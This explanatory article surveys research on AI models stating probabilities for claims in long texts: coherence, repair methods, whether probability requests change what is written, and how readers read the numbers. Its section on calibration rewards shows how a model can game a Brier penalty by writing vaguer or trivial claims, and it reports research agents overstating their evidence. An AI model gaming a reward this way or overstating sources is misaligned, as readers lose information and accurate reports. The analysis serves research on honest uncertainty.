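Zhu and Griffiths give the example of a forecaster who expects a fair coin to land heads with 60% probability and tails with 40%. The two figures are coherent, but both are wrong. Similarly, a text about Ravnskog could give 95% to "She was Swedish", 5% to "She was not Swedish" and 97% to "She was Scandinavian". These figures are also coherent, but the first two are badly wrong because she was Norwegian.

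Incoherent probabilities can also have low error. The 80% and 90% on the medal sentences are incoherent, but both sentences are true, so their average squared error is only 0.025. Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Giving 80% to every sentence in the biography was perfectly calibrated, but the same policy would give 80% to both a claim and its negation.

Extreme confidence makes some coherence tests easy to pass. Dragonevskiy measured the token probabilities of small Qwen2.5 models on groups of related yes-or-no questions. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent by the study's main measure, but it also gave probabilities near 0% or 100% on most questions. When it compared mountain heights and river lengths, its answers to reworded or negated questions often conflicted. A good coherence score is therefore hard to interpret without checking that the probabilities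 vary with how likely the model is to be right.

### Repairing incoherent figures

A direct repair is to replace the probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, as in the medal example. Paleka and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4o mini, generating related questions and adjusting the forecasts to be more consistent with each other. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more coherent on other rules or more accurate. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of a better Brier score, which covers the whole set of related probabilities, not the original question alone.

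Dragonevskiy found that making probabilities consistent can make some answers worse. Adjusting a small model's probabilities for statements and their negations raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, but forcing two wordings of the same claim to agree lowered accuracy from 50% to 47%. If one wording gets a good answer and the other a bad one, a compromise between them may favor the wrong answer.

Training a model to avoid Dutch books can also make its probabilities coherent but uninformative, as happened in half the training runs of Dragonevskiy's first experiment. Some models moved every probability to 50%, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Adding a Brier penalty on statements known to be true or false mostly prevented this. The median violation of the negation rule then fell from 0.237 to 0.0015, with no loss of accuracy on other facts.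 These results came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the same settings were less stable on a 7-billion-parameter one.

The most promising fix for long texts treats incoherent probabilities as a sign that the model lacks information. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) suggest that a model tends to give any plausible claim a high probability when it has little information about the subject. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that Ravnskog grew up in Bergen. The method has the model generate alternatives, such as Oslo and Trondheim, and rate each one in a separate request. If Oslo gets 60% and Trondheim 50%, the three probabilities total 200%, and dividing by that total lowers Bergen to 45%. If the alternatives get 5% each, the total is 100% and Bergen stays at 90%. A small classifier reduces the weight of alternatives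 that overlap with each other or don't contradict the original claim.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin then average the result with sampling agreement. To test the method, they split finished biographies of 183 people into claims. The model's own rating of a claim was the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the claim was right, not a percentage written in the text.

| Model | Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
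|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Own rating | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | Own rating, normalized | 0.191 | 0.263 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | Sampling agreement | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | Average of the last two | 0.076 | 0.202 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Own rating | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Own rating, normalized | 0.123 | 0.230 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Sampling agreement | 0.197 | 0.233 | 0.79 |
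| Gemma-3-4B | Average of the last two | 0.172 | 0.210 | 0.79 |

Normalizing greatly improved the models' own ratings. Using the average accuracy as the probability for every claim never scores worse than 0.25, so the raw ratings did much worse than a single fixed probability would have. The combined figures were better calibrated than sampling agreement alone, but hardly better at ranking claims. For Qwen3-8B, most of the gain came from a change in the overall level of the figures.

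If a model has a firm misconception, it will rate the false claim high and the alternatives low, and normalizing won't correct the error. Some claims also lack obvious alternatives. For example, it is harder to list everything else Ravnskog's workshop might have done than to list other cities where she could have grown up. The method used ten extra steps per answer and worked less well without token probabilities. On difficult short questions, the text-only version for GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.75 for sampling agreement.

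### Figures written in the same answer

No published study appears to have tested whether the probabilities in one long answer are consistent with each other. Meyer and colleagues scored the probabilities in DeepSeek Flash's biographies only against the truth. The conflicting sentences about *Daubert* from Zhang and colleagues are a single example.

Two experiments come close to testing this, with different results. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 stock questions in one request. Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text together, but its probabilities were no more coherent than before. The difference may arise because GPT-OSS-120B can reason in writing and adjust its probabilities to fit, while Jev returns only probabilities. Jev's design isn't public, so this is a guess.

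Even the good result may not carry over to a biography, because the 14 stock questions were an explicit list of closely related events, while related claims in a biography may be paragraphs apart, with unrelated ones in between. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about two events at a time. Pairing an event with its opposite made the probabilities more coherent, but pairing events where neither included the other made them less coherent than asking about each alone.

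Agreement within one answer would also be weak evidence that the probabilities reflect a settled judgment. Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask about alternatives in separate requests because a model that sees the alternatives together can use arithmetic to make its probabilities add up. A model can also repeat an earlier 80% when it restates a claim, without reassessing it.

Researchers could take a long report with a probability on each claim and check whether claims repeated in the summary have the same probability there. They could then ask the model, in new conversations, for the probabilities of the same claims, their negations and more general versions of them. If the figures agreed only within the report, the likely explanation would be that the model had copied them or calculated some from others.

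An even simpler check is to ask the model for the expected number of false sentences in its text. If the model is coherent, this number must equal the sum of the sentences' chances of error, however the errors are related. For the ten sentences about Ravnskog, that sum is 2.2, so an answer of zero or five would contradict the probabilities the model gave.

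## Does asking for probabilities change what gets written?

Tests of accuracy and coherence assess text that is already written, but asking for probabilities may change what gets written. Several things could happen to the false sentence in Ravnskog's biography, "In 1912 she opened a map workshop in Riga with her brother Nils" (the workshop opened in 1913).

| Effect of the request | What the biography contains |
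|---|---|
| Same text with a number | In 1912 she opened a map workshop in Riga with her brother Nils (80%). |
| Fewer claims | No sentence about the workshop |
| Vaguer claims | She opened a map workshop before the First World War (95%). |
| Safer topics | Riga was a major Baltic port (99%). |
| Added hedges | She may have opened a map workshop in Riga in about 1912 (80%). |
| More checking | In 1913 she opened a map workshop in Riga with her brother Nils (95%). |

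Leaving the workshop out, describing it vaguely, writing about the port and checking the year all remove the error, but only checking gives the reader the right year. A higher accuracy score can't show which of these happened.

Asking a model for probabilities can change any of the claims it writes. Each percentage can also affect the claims that come after it, though not the one before it. After writing 50% twice, for example, the model might choose a safer claim next. A model that reasons before it answers could also look for claims it can rate highly, or check the doubtful ones.

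The effect also depends on whether the model was only told to give probabilities or was trained to give them. An instruction affects only one answer. Because training changes the model itself, it could make the text more cautious even when nobody asks for probabilities.

### Short answers with and without a number

*Darmok* (2026), which describes a system for solving cryptic crosswords, reports a test of whether asking for confidence changes a model's answers. The researchers gave Gemini and Claude 463 clues, once with a prompt that asked the model to score and justify its confidence and once with that part removed. Accuracy hardly changed. When both prompts produced an answer, the two answers matched 98.4% of the time for Gemini and 95.9% for Claude. Repeating the same prompt in another session produced matching answers 99.7% and 96.7% of the time, so asking for confidence had little or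 no effect beyond normal variation.

A shorter prompt that asked for neither an explanation nor a confidence score lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points for Gemini and 2.1 for Claude, although Claude's drop could be due to chance. Writing an explanation may therefore have helped the models, but adding a confidence score didn't.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on eight tasks. Removing the request for confidence left accuracy unchanged. It slightly shifted the token probabilities of base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, but had no significant effect on instruction-tuned models.

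These tasks leave little room for caution. A crossword answer has a fixed number of letters, so the model can't give a vaguer answer or move on to an easier topic, as it could in a biography.

When people rate their confidence during a test, doing so can change how well they perform, an effect psychologists call reactivity. In experiments with a standard reasoning test, Kit Double and Damian Birney found that the ratings tended to help people who started out confident and hurt those who didn't. A rating may prompt someone to check an answer, or it may draw attention to their doubts. The results for models show no sign of a similar effect on short answers.

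### Asking for uncertainty in words

Other researchers have told models to express uncertainty in words, which could affect a text in a similar way to asking for percentages.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, mostly on short answers, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the decisiveness of a model's wording matched the consistency of its repeated answers. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models wrote decisively even when their repeated answers disagreed, and most scored about 0.5 or less. Adding one raised the score by up to about 0.2, but that figure uses the best of several instructions for each set of questions, so a single instruction would usually achieve less. Even with these instructions, the models often failed to hedge where their repeated answers disagreed.

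In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B write biographies and long answers to questions from LongFact and WildHallu, with and without an instruction to express uncertainty about unfamiliar information. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against outside sources. The paper reports the accuracy and the number of false claims for each version, from which we can calculate the number of true claims. The table includes only claims the models stated without hedging.

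| Model and questions | True claims, plain prompt | True claims, told to express uncertainty | False claims, plain prompt | False claims, told to express uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 17.7 | 17.2 | 27.9 | 22.3 |
| Mistral, LongFact | 28.4 | 14.2 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 20.8 | 15.9 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama, biographies | 22.0 | 17.4 | 20.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama, LongFact | 43.9 | 22.3 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
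| Llama, WildHallu | 18.1 | 12.2 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

Mistral's biographies improved, with 5.6 fewer false claims and almost as many true ones. On LongFact, both models stated only about half as many true claims as before. Llama's accuracy there rose from 86% to 89%, but true claims made up 82% of the net reduction in claims, close to the 86% expected if claims were dropped at random.

The instruction may not have caused the whole reduction, because the prompts also differed in other wording. Some of the missing true claims may also have reappeared with a hedge, in many cases a misplaced one. On LongFact, when the models were asked directly about the specific facts they had hedged, they got only about 30% wrong. They also tended to hedge in general terms, with sentences like "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life", so a reader can't tell which facts are doubtful.

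*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes it harder for models to avoid difficult facts by listing the details each answer must cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time. To find out which details a model knew, the researchers asked about each one separately five times and counted it as known if at least one answer was right. They told ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. In long answers, no model did so for more than 6% of the details it didn't know.

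The same kind of instruction produced very few hedges in *UNCLE*, which suggests that much of the reduction in *LoGU* came from models leaving things out. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

### Research reports and unread sources

More recently, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how often AI agents that search the web and write reports overstate their evidence. They extracted each report's main conclusions, collected the passages for and against each one from the cited documents, and had GPT-5 score the conclusion from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the conclusion fairly reflects the evidence, 3 means it leaves out an important qualification, and 5 means it is fundamentally misleading. For each of the seven systems on each of the four question sets, at least 22%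 of conclusions scored 3 or higher.

The researchers then tried two remedies on 61 questions, using Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Luna 5.6. In one, they instructed the agent to state the conditions under which a result held, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid conclusive language that the sources didn't support. In the other, they gave the agent the full text of the documents its first report had cited and turned off web search.

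| What the agent received | Sonnet 5, mean score | Sonnet 5, conclusions | Luna 5.6, mean score | Luna 5.6, conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question and web search | 2.54 | 407 | 1.95 | 416 |
| Instructions added | 2.23 | 391 | 1.88 | 397 |
| Full documents instead of search | 2.38 | 394 | 1.80 | 390 |
| Documents and instructions | 1.78 | 367 | 1.52 | 378 |

With both remedies, the share of Sonnet 5's conclusions that scored 3 or higher fell from 61% to 25%. The instructions alone did less, probably because the agents had read so little. An agent that hasn't read a study can soften its language but can't report the study's limits. In their original reports on these questions, Sonnet 5 had fetched only 2% of the pages it cited, though its search results may have included some of the text of the others, and Luna had opened 19%.

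The more careful reports weren't obviously emptier. With both remedies, they contained 9% to 10% fewer main conclusions but were 30% to 40% longer. In one example, both versions of Luna's report recommended the same combination of privacy techniques for hospital data, and the careful version added that these techniques reduce the legal and technical barriers but don't eliminate them.

But the score measures only overstatement, so a conclusion too vague to be useful can still get a 1. The score is also somewhat subjective. GPT-5 gave the same score as a human annotator on 56% of 73 conclusions, about as often as a second annotator did (58%).

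These instructions were to use careful wording, not to give numbers. A request for percentages might not have the same effect, because a model could leave an overstated conclusion unchanged and add "(80%)" after it.

### Why a calibration reward favors safe claims

Training a model to minimize the Brier penalty can lead it to write vaguer claims. Suppose a model correctly gives a 70% probability to "Ravnskog was born in March 1871" and 99% to "Ravnskog was born in the nineteenth century". When a claim's stated probability p is its true chance, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the month and 0.0099 for the century. Both probabilities are calibrated, but the expected penalty is about 21 times larger for the specific claim. The vague claim is nearly useless, though, since a woman who opened a workshop in 1913 was almost certainly born in the nineteenth century.

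The best strategy depends on how the training adds up the scores:

- If it averages the penalty over all claims, the model gains by replacing risky claims with safe ones or by diluting them. Adding nine claims at 99% to the one about March 1871 lowers the average penalty from 0.21 to 0.03.
- If it sums the penalties, every claim costs something, so the best text is an empty one.
- If it sums 1 minus the squared error, every claim earns something, so the model gains by adding as many trivial claims as it can.

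Giving one point for each true claim makes the problem worse. The claim about the month would score 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 points on average, while the claim about the century would score 0.99 − 0.0099 = 0.98.

The reward has to depend on how informative a true claim is. If a correct month earns 0.5 points and a correct century 0.1, naming the month averages 0.35 − 0.21 = 0.14 points and naming the century averages 0.099 − 0.0099 = 0.09, so the model scores higher with the more specific claim. The extra reward doesn't encourage the model to misstate its confidence, because it is the same whatever probability the model writes.

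The size of the reward also determines how much guessing pays. If a true claim earns v points, including it rather than leaving it out pays when

pv − p(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1 − v

At v = 0.5, including a claim raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 50% chance of being true. At v = 1, including even wild guesses raises the expected score, as long as the model gives them appropriately low probabilities.

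Informativeness is hard to measure. Counting claims would reward a model for splitting one fact into several or adding obvious ones. A fixed list of facts to cover, as in *UNCLE*, is harder to exploit. Another solution is to reward text for helping readers answer questions, as Band and colleagues did in training, since a vague claim such as "born in the nineteenth century" is little help to a reader who has to give the year.

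### What training did to the text

*LoVeC* used a reward that could make a model too cautious. Zhang and colleagues list the model's ability to revise its content for better calibration as an advantage of reinforcement learning. Under their published GRPO reward, a wholly correct sentence with a confidence score of 10 gets 33.1 points, and a 70% correct sentence with a score of 7 gets 28.6. They mention informativeness as a secondary objective, but the published reward function contains only a small bonus for accuracy and a penalty for badly formatted scores.

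Still, training changed the text very little. On WildHallu, Llama-3-8B's answers averaged 134 words with a factuality score of 0.72 before training, 131 words with a score of 0.73 after GRPO, and 134 words with a score of 0.74 after DPO. After GRPO, the sentences within each answer differed from one another as much as before, and the vocabulary was about as varied. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 answers from each trained model and found no systematic repetition.

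A large shift towards safe sentences would have raised the factuality score by more than the observed 0.01. For example, if the model had replaced a tenth of its sentences, with an average score of 0.4, by wholly correct ones, the overall score would have risen by 0.06. The GRPO training also penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, which may have limited changes to the text. DPO gave the model little reason to change the text, because the two answers in each pair contained the same sentences.

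A smaller loss of detail could have gone unnoticed, because the study didn't count claims or measure how specific they were. For example, changing "born in March 1871" to "born in the nineteenth century" removes detail but barely changes the length of the text.

In *LoGU*, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite some of the false claims in a model's answers as admissions of uncertainty, such as "I am not sure when she was born". They trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer the rewritten answers to the originals, and to prefer the originals to versions that hedged true claims.

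| Mistral-7B's answers | True claims | False claims | Hedged claims | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before training | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | 401 |
| Biographies, after training | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 256 |
| LongFact, before training | 28.4 | 4.6 | – | 283 |
| LongFact, after training | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 278 |
| WildHallu, before training | 20.8 | 8.3 | – | 212 |
| WildHallu, after training | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 267 |

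After Yang and colleagues' training, the number of true claims fell by 9% to 31%, although they conclude that the training effectively preserves the total information content. On LongFact, the number fell by 23% even though the answers were almost as long as before. Stable length in *LoVeC* is therefore weak evidence that the answers kept their information.

Training often gave a better tradeoff between keeping true claims and removing false ones than the instruction did. On LongFact, the trained Mistral's answers averaged 21.8 true claims, compared with 14.2 for the untrained model when told to express uncertainty, with similar numbers of false claims. On biographies, training removed more true claims than the instruction did, but also far more false ones.

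Readers may find answers more helpful even if some claims are lost. People gave the highest helpfulness ratings to answers from a model trained on texts with about 20% of their claims hedged. Ratings for helpfulness and fluency fell when the share was 60%.

Training worked less well in *UNCLE*, where it mostly made the model more cautious, including about details it knew. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on long answers with hedges, which raised the share of unknown details that it marked as uncertain from 1.1% to 40.7%. But the share of known details that it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. The share of all details that it handled well, by stating a known one correctly or hedging an unknown one, barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%.

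### A test that would isolate the effect

A controlled experiment on long text could use the same model and sources to write about each person in four ways:

1. a plain biography
2. a biography with the chance that each claim is true
3. a biography that expresses uncertainty in words, without numbers
4. a biography with an unrelated number after each claim, such as its position in the text

The fourth version is needed because numbering every claim could itself make sentences shorter and simpler. Researchers should also generate the plain biography twice, since any two drafts will differ. The crossword study included a similar comparison. Without it, the 4% of clues on which Claude changed its answer would have looked like an effect of the request.

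The researchers should remove the probabilities before the texts are checked, so that the checkers can't tell which version they are reading. They should count true, false, undecided and hedged claims, and record how many searches the model made. They also need a measure of detail that doesn't depend on how a sentence divides into claims. One option is to write 20 questions about each person in advance, such as "In what year did she open her workshop?", and have readers answer them from the text alone.

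If the second version gives readers fewer wrong answers and as many right ones as the plain version, the model has probably checked its claims or dropped mainly the false ones. If it leaves more questions unanswered and gives fewer right answers, the model has become vaguer or left things out. If the answers differ no more than between two plain drafts, the request has probably just added numbers. If the difference in right answers between two drafts about the same person has a standard deviation of 3, the test would need about 70 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of one answer.

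Researchers could also separate the quality of the probabilities from the difficulty of the text. Meyer and colleagues kept short answers fixed when they asked for confidence again, and the same approach would work here. Researchers could remove the percentages from the second version, then have the model rate the claims in that version and in the plain biography in new conversations. If the second version gets better calibration scores in this test, its claims are easier to rate.

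Researchers could separate the effect of asking for percentages from the effect of calibration training by running the plain and percentage versions of the prompt on a model before and after that training. If the plain biography changes, the training affects what the model writes even when nobody asks for numbers. They could also give the model the first half of a biography, with every claim marked 95% in one version and 40% in another, and let it write the rest. If the model writes more vaguely after the low percentages, the percentages themselves are affecting the text.

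## What do readers take the numbers to mean?

Readers can misunderstand a probability even if it is accurate, is consistent with the other probabilities, and adding it hasn't changed the text. A good display should help readers understand what the probability refers to, trust the text as much as it deserves, check the claims most likely to be wrong, and make better decisions. A display can do well at one of these and badly at another.

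How readers interpret the percentages in the Ravnskog biography affects which sentences they check. A reader who thinks 80% means "somebody has confirmed this" might check only the two sentences marked 50%, and so find the error about her languages but miss the one about Riga. A reader who knows that 80% means a one-in-five chance of error might check all six sentences marked 80% or lower and find both errors.

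### Thirty percent of what?

Rain forecasts are a useful comparison, because Americans have seen percentages in them since 1965. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a fall 2002 survey of 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens about what such a forecast means. The survey offered three interpretations: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean.

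About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the correct one of three interpretations of a 30% chance of rain, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. Most Europeans who got it wrong thought it would rain for 30% of the time, and they tended to pick the correct interpretation as the least appropriate. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, a few people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

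The forecast doesn't specify its reference class, the group of cases the percentage refers to. An "80%" in an AI text has the same problem, because the reader has no cue to think of all the claims the model marks 80%.

Seeing rain probabilities for years doesn't seem to teach people much about what they mean. Dutch forecasts had used them since 1975, yet respondents in Amsterdam did no better than those in the other European cities. *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020) reports a 2017 survey that put a similar question to a representative sample of 1,004 Germans. Only 23% chose the correct interpretation, fewer than random guessing would produce, and 47% thought the percentage referred to how much of the area would get rain. Of 144 experts at the German weather service, 77% were right.

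Misunderstanding a rain forecast may not change what people do. People who interpreted the probability correctly told Gigerenzer and colleagues that they would take an umbrella once the chance of rain reached 56%, on average. The average was 54% for people who thought the probability meant how much of the day it would rain, and 51% for those who thought it meant how much of the region would get rain. Misunderstanding a probability in AI-written text could matter more if it leads a reader to skip checking a claim.

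For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users about confidence figures. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a chatbot reporting high confidence had already double-checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the same interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation is.

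Readers may understand a probability better if the text says what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, and later found that many expected problems in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Patients seemed more at ease once he told them that three to five of every ten people who took the drug had such problems. Similarly, an AI model could write "about eight in ten of the claims I mark 80% turn out to be true", but it should only do so if someone has measured this.

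### Numbers beside words

Adding numbers to probability words helps readers, but less than one might expect. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences containing terms such as "very likely" and asked what probability the sentences' authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look up the panel's definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term. The table combines the first two groups.

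| Term | Official meaning | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" when the sentence didn't include a numerical range. Adding the range reduced the share of answers outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%. But the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean 17%, even with a range below 10% printed next to it.

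Being able to look up the definitions helped readers only a little. Explaining an AI report's percentages beside the claims might therefore help more than explaining them in a note at the top.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than intended. Budescu's university, Fordham, reports that most readers took "very likely" to mean about 70%. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, adding numerical ranges to the terms raised the share of answers that matched the official meanings from 27% to 40%.

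These studies show that readers bring their own expectations to a probability and may not accept the printed one. The studies put ranges next to words, so they don't show how people would interpret "95%" on its own.

### How much one percentage changes trust

People tend to trust AI answers too much even when no percentage is attached. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Their "calibration gap" is the difference in calibration error between the two, and their "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answers were any better.

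The researchers then matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence in each answer. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested, though people's confidence generally still had a higher calibration error than the models' confidence. So wording alone can convey some of a model's information about its reliability to readers. The experiments covered one answer at a time, not long texts.

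Warren and colleagues tested percentages directly, in an experiment with 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong (one advised watering the snake plant every day). The answer came with one of six displays:

- no mark
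- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

The confidence level had little effect on how accurate people rated the answers. Across the four displays that expressed confidence, answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those marked as low-confidence averaged 3.62. The effect was not detectably larger for percentages than for the other displays. If people had translated 85% and 30% directly onto the scale, the ratings would have differed by about 2.2 points instead of 0.15. They could also judge the answer itself, so we shouldn't expect the full difference,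 but most of them must have given the figure very little weight.

Readers initially trusted percentages the least of the six displays. They trusted them significantly less than plain labels and source icons, but only by about an eighth to a sixth of a standard deviation. Lower trust may be appropriate when half of the answers are wrong. Source icons may invite unwarranted trust, since readers trusted them relatively highly in a screenshot where nobody could open a source.

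The experiment can't show whether good confidence figures would help people. The researchers gave high and low figures to right and wrong answers alike, so that they could separate the effect of the figure from the effect of the answer's correctness. As a result, the figures were no evidence of which answers were right.

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer mattered. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and it fell further when the wrong answer had been marked as high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious figures may be preferable. But a model that writes 70% on claims that are true 90% of the time also misinforms its readers, and would lead them to check many true claims. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong on one in twenty of the claims it marks 95%, so readers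 of long texts will regularly see confident claims turn out to be false.

### Marks inside an answer

A percentage for a whole answer can't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed uncertainty marks help. They gave 192 people, nearly all with a university degree, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

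A quarter of the readers saw no marks. Another quarter saw one percentage, stated by the model, for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. The last group saw the text with darker shading on words with lower token probabilities. The diagram is the closest of the three to claim-level probabilities.

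| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One percentage | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Percentage on each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The shading increased agreement with the model by about six points whether the model was right or wrong, so the gains and losses canceled out. It seems to have made the answers more persuasive without helping people tell which ones to believe. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

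The diagram made people check less. The estimated share of questions on which they clicked a link fell from 56% without marks to 32% with the diagram, and the share on which they searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. They also reported relying more on the AI's answer. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the percentages as a substitute for looking things up. Any text with a probability on each claim carries this risk, because a reader may feel that someone has already checked the claims.

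The same diagram also made people less sure of their own answers. That was probably an improvement, since they had rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 but were right only about two-thirds of the time. The diagram didn't measurably hurt accuracy, perhaps because checking such hard questions did little good anyway. One participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got half of the questions right.

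The displays differed in format (a bar, a diagram and a heat map) and in how their figures were produced, as well as in level of detail. We therefore can't attribute the drop in checking to the number of percentages alone. The researchers also chose not to select answers with good confidence figures, and better figures might have led to better decisions.

### Finding errors in a long answer

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, studied the task closest to reading a tagged report. They asked 18 people aged 18 to 26 to review long answers from Qwen3-8B before passing them to an imaginary teammate. The answers were biographies, accounts of events or scientific explanations, and all contained errors. Participants could check only five items in each answer.

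Each person used two displays, on different texts. One labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, marked the words or relations that might be wrong, ranked them in a list, and explained what could be wrong with each and how to check it. Both displays used the same method to produce estimates for sentences and smaller pieces of text, so they differed mostly in presentation.

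| Outcome | Label on every sentence | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Time for the whole task, in minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |

U-Lens greatly improved participants' choice of what to check, but the smaller improvement in their judgments was not statistically significant. About 97% of the items they checked with U-Lens contained an error, yet they judged more than a quarter of those items incorrectly, even with Wikipedia open.

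The marks directed readers' checking better, but six participants worried that they broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully, and another said they would never have checked an unmarked sentence. An error the model made confidently would be unmarked, and so harder to catch with the display than without it. The test had no version without marks, so it couldn't measure this effect or show whether labels on every sentence are better than no labels.

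### Numbers or hedges

Percentages are easy to ignore or misread. Words such as "probably" fit naturally into a sentence and might work better, but readers have to guess how much doubt the words express as well as what the doubt is about.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human ratings of hedges. GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote answers to factual questions at five levels of confidence. For each of 10,000 of these answers, five people rated how confident it sounded, from 0 to 100.

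The researchers then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that reliable raters gave for that level. About a quarter of the 50,000 ratings passed, and only 1,622 answers still had the three ratings needed to stay in the dataset. Some rejected ratings were careless, but others may have been honest disagreement, so the final dataset makes people look more consistent than they are.

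Tao and colleagues used the ratings to train a small program that estimates how confident a sentence sounds to people, so they could score hedges the same way as stated percentages. The table compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions, first told to hedge when uncertain and then asked for a number.

| Model and questions | ECE, hedges | ECE, numbers | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
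| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, SimpleQA | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, NQ-Open | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, PopQA | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

In every row, numbers separated right from wrong answers at least as well as hedges did, which made them more informative for a reader deciding which claims to check. Hedges were better calibrated on two of the three sets of questions, though neither form was well calibrated. But these scores are based on the assumption that every reader interprets a hedge as the average rater does.

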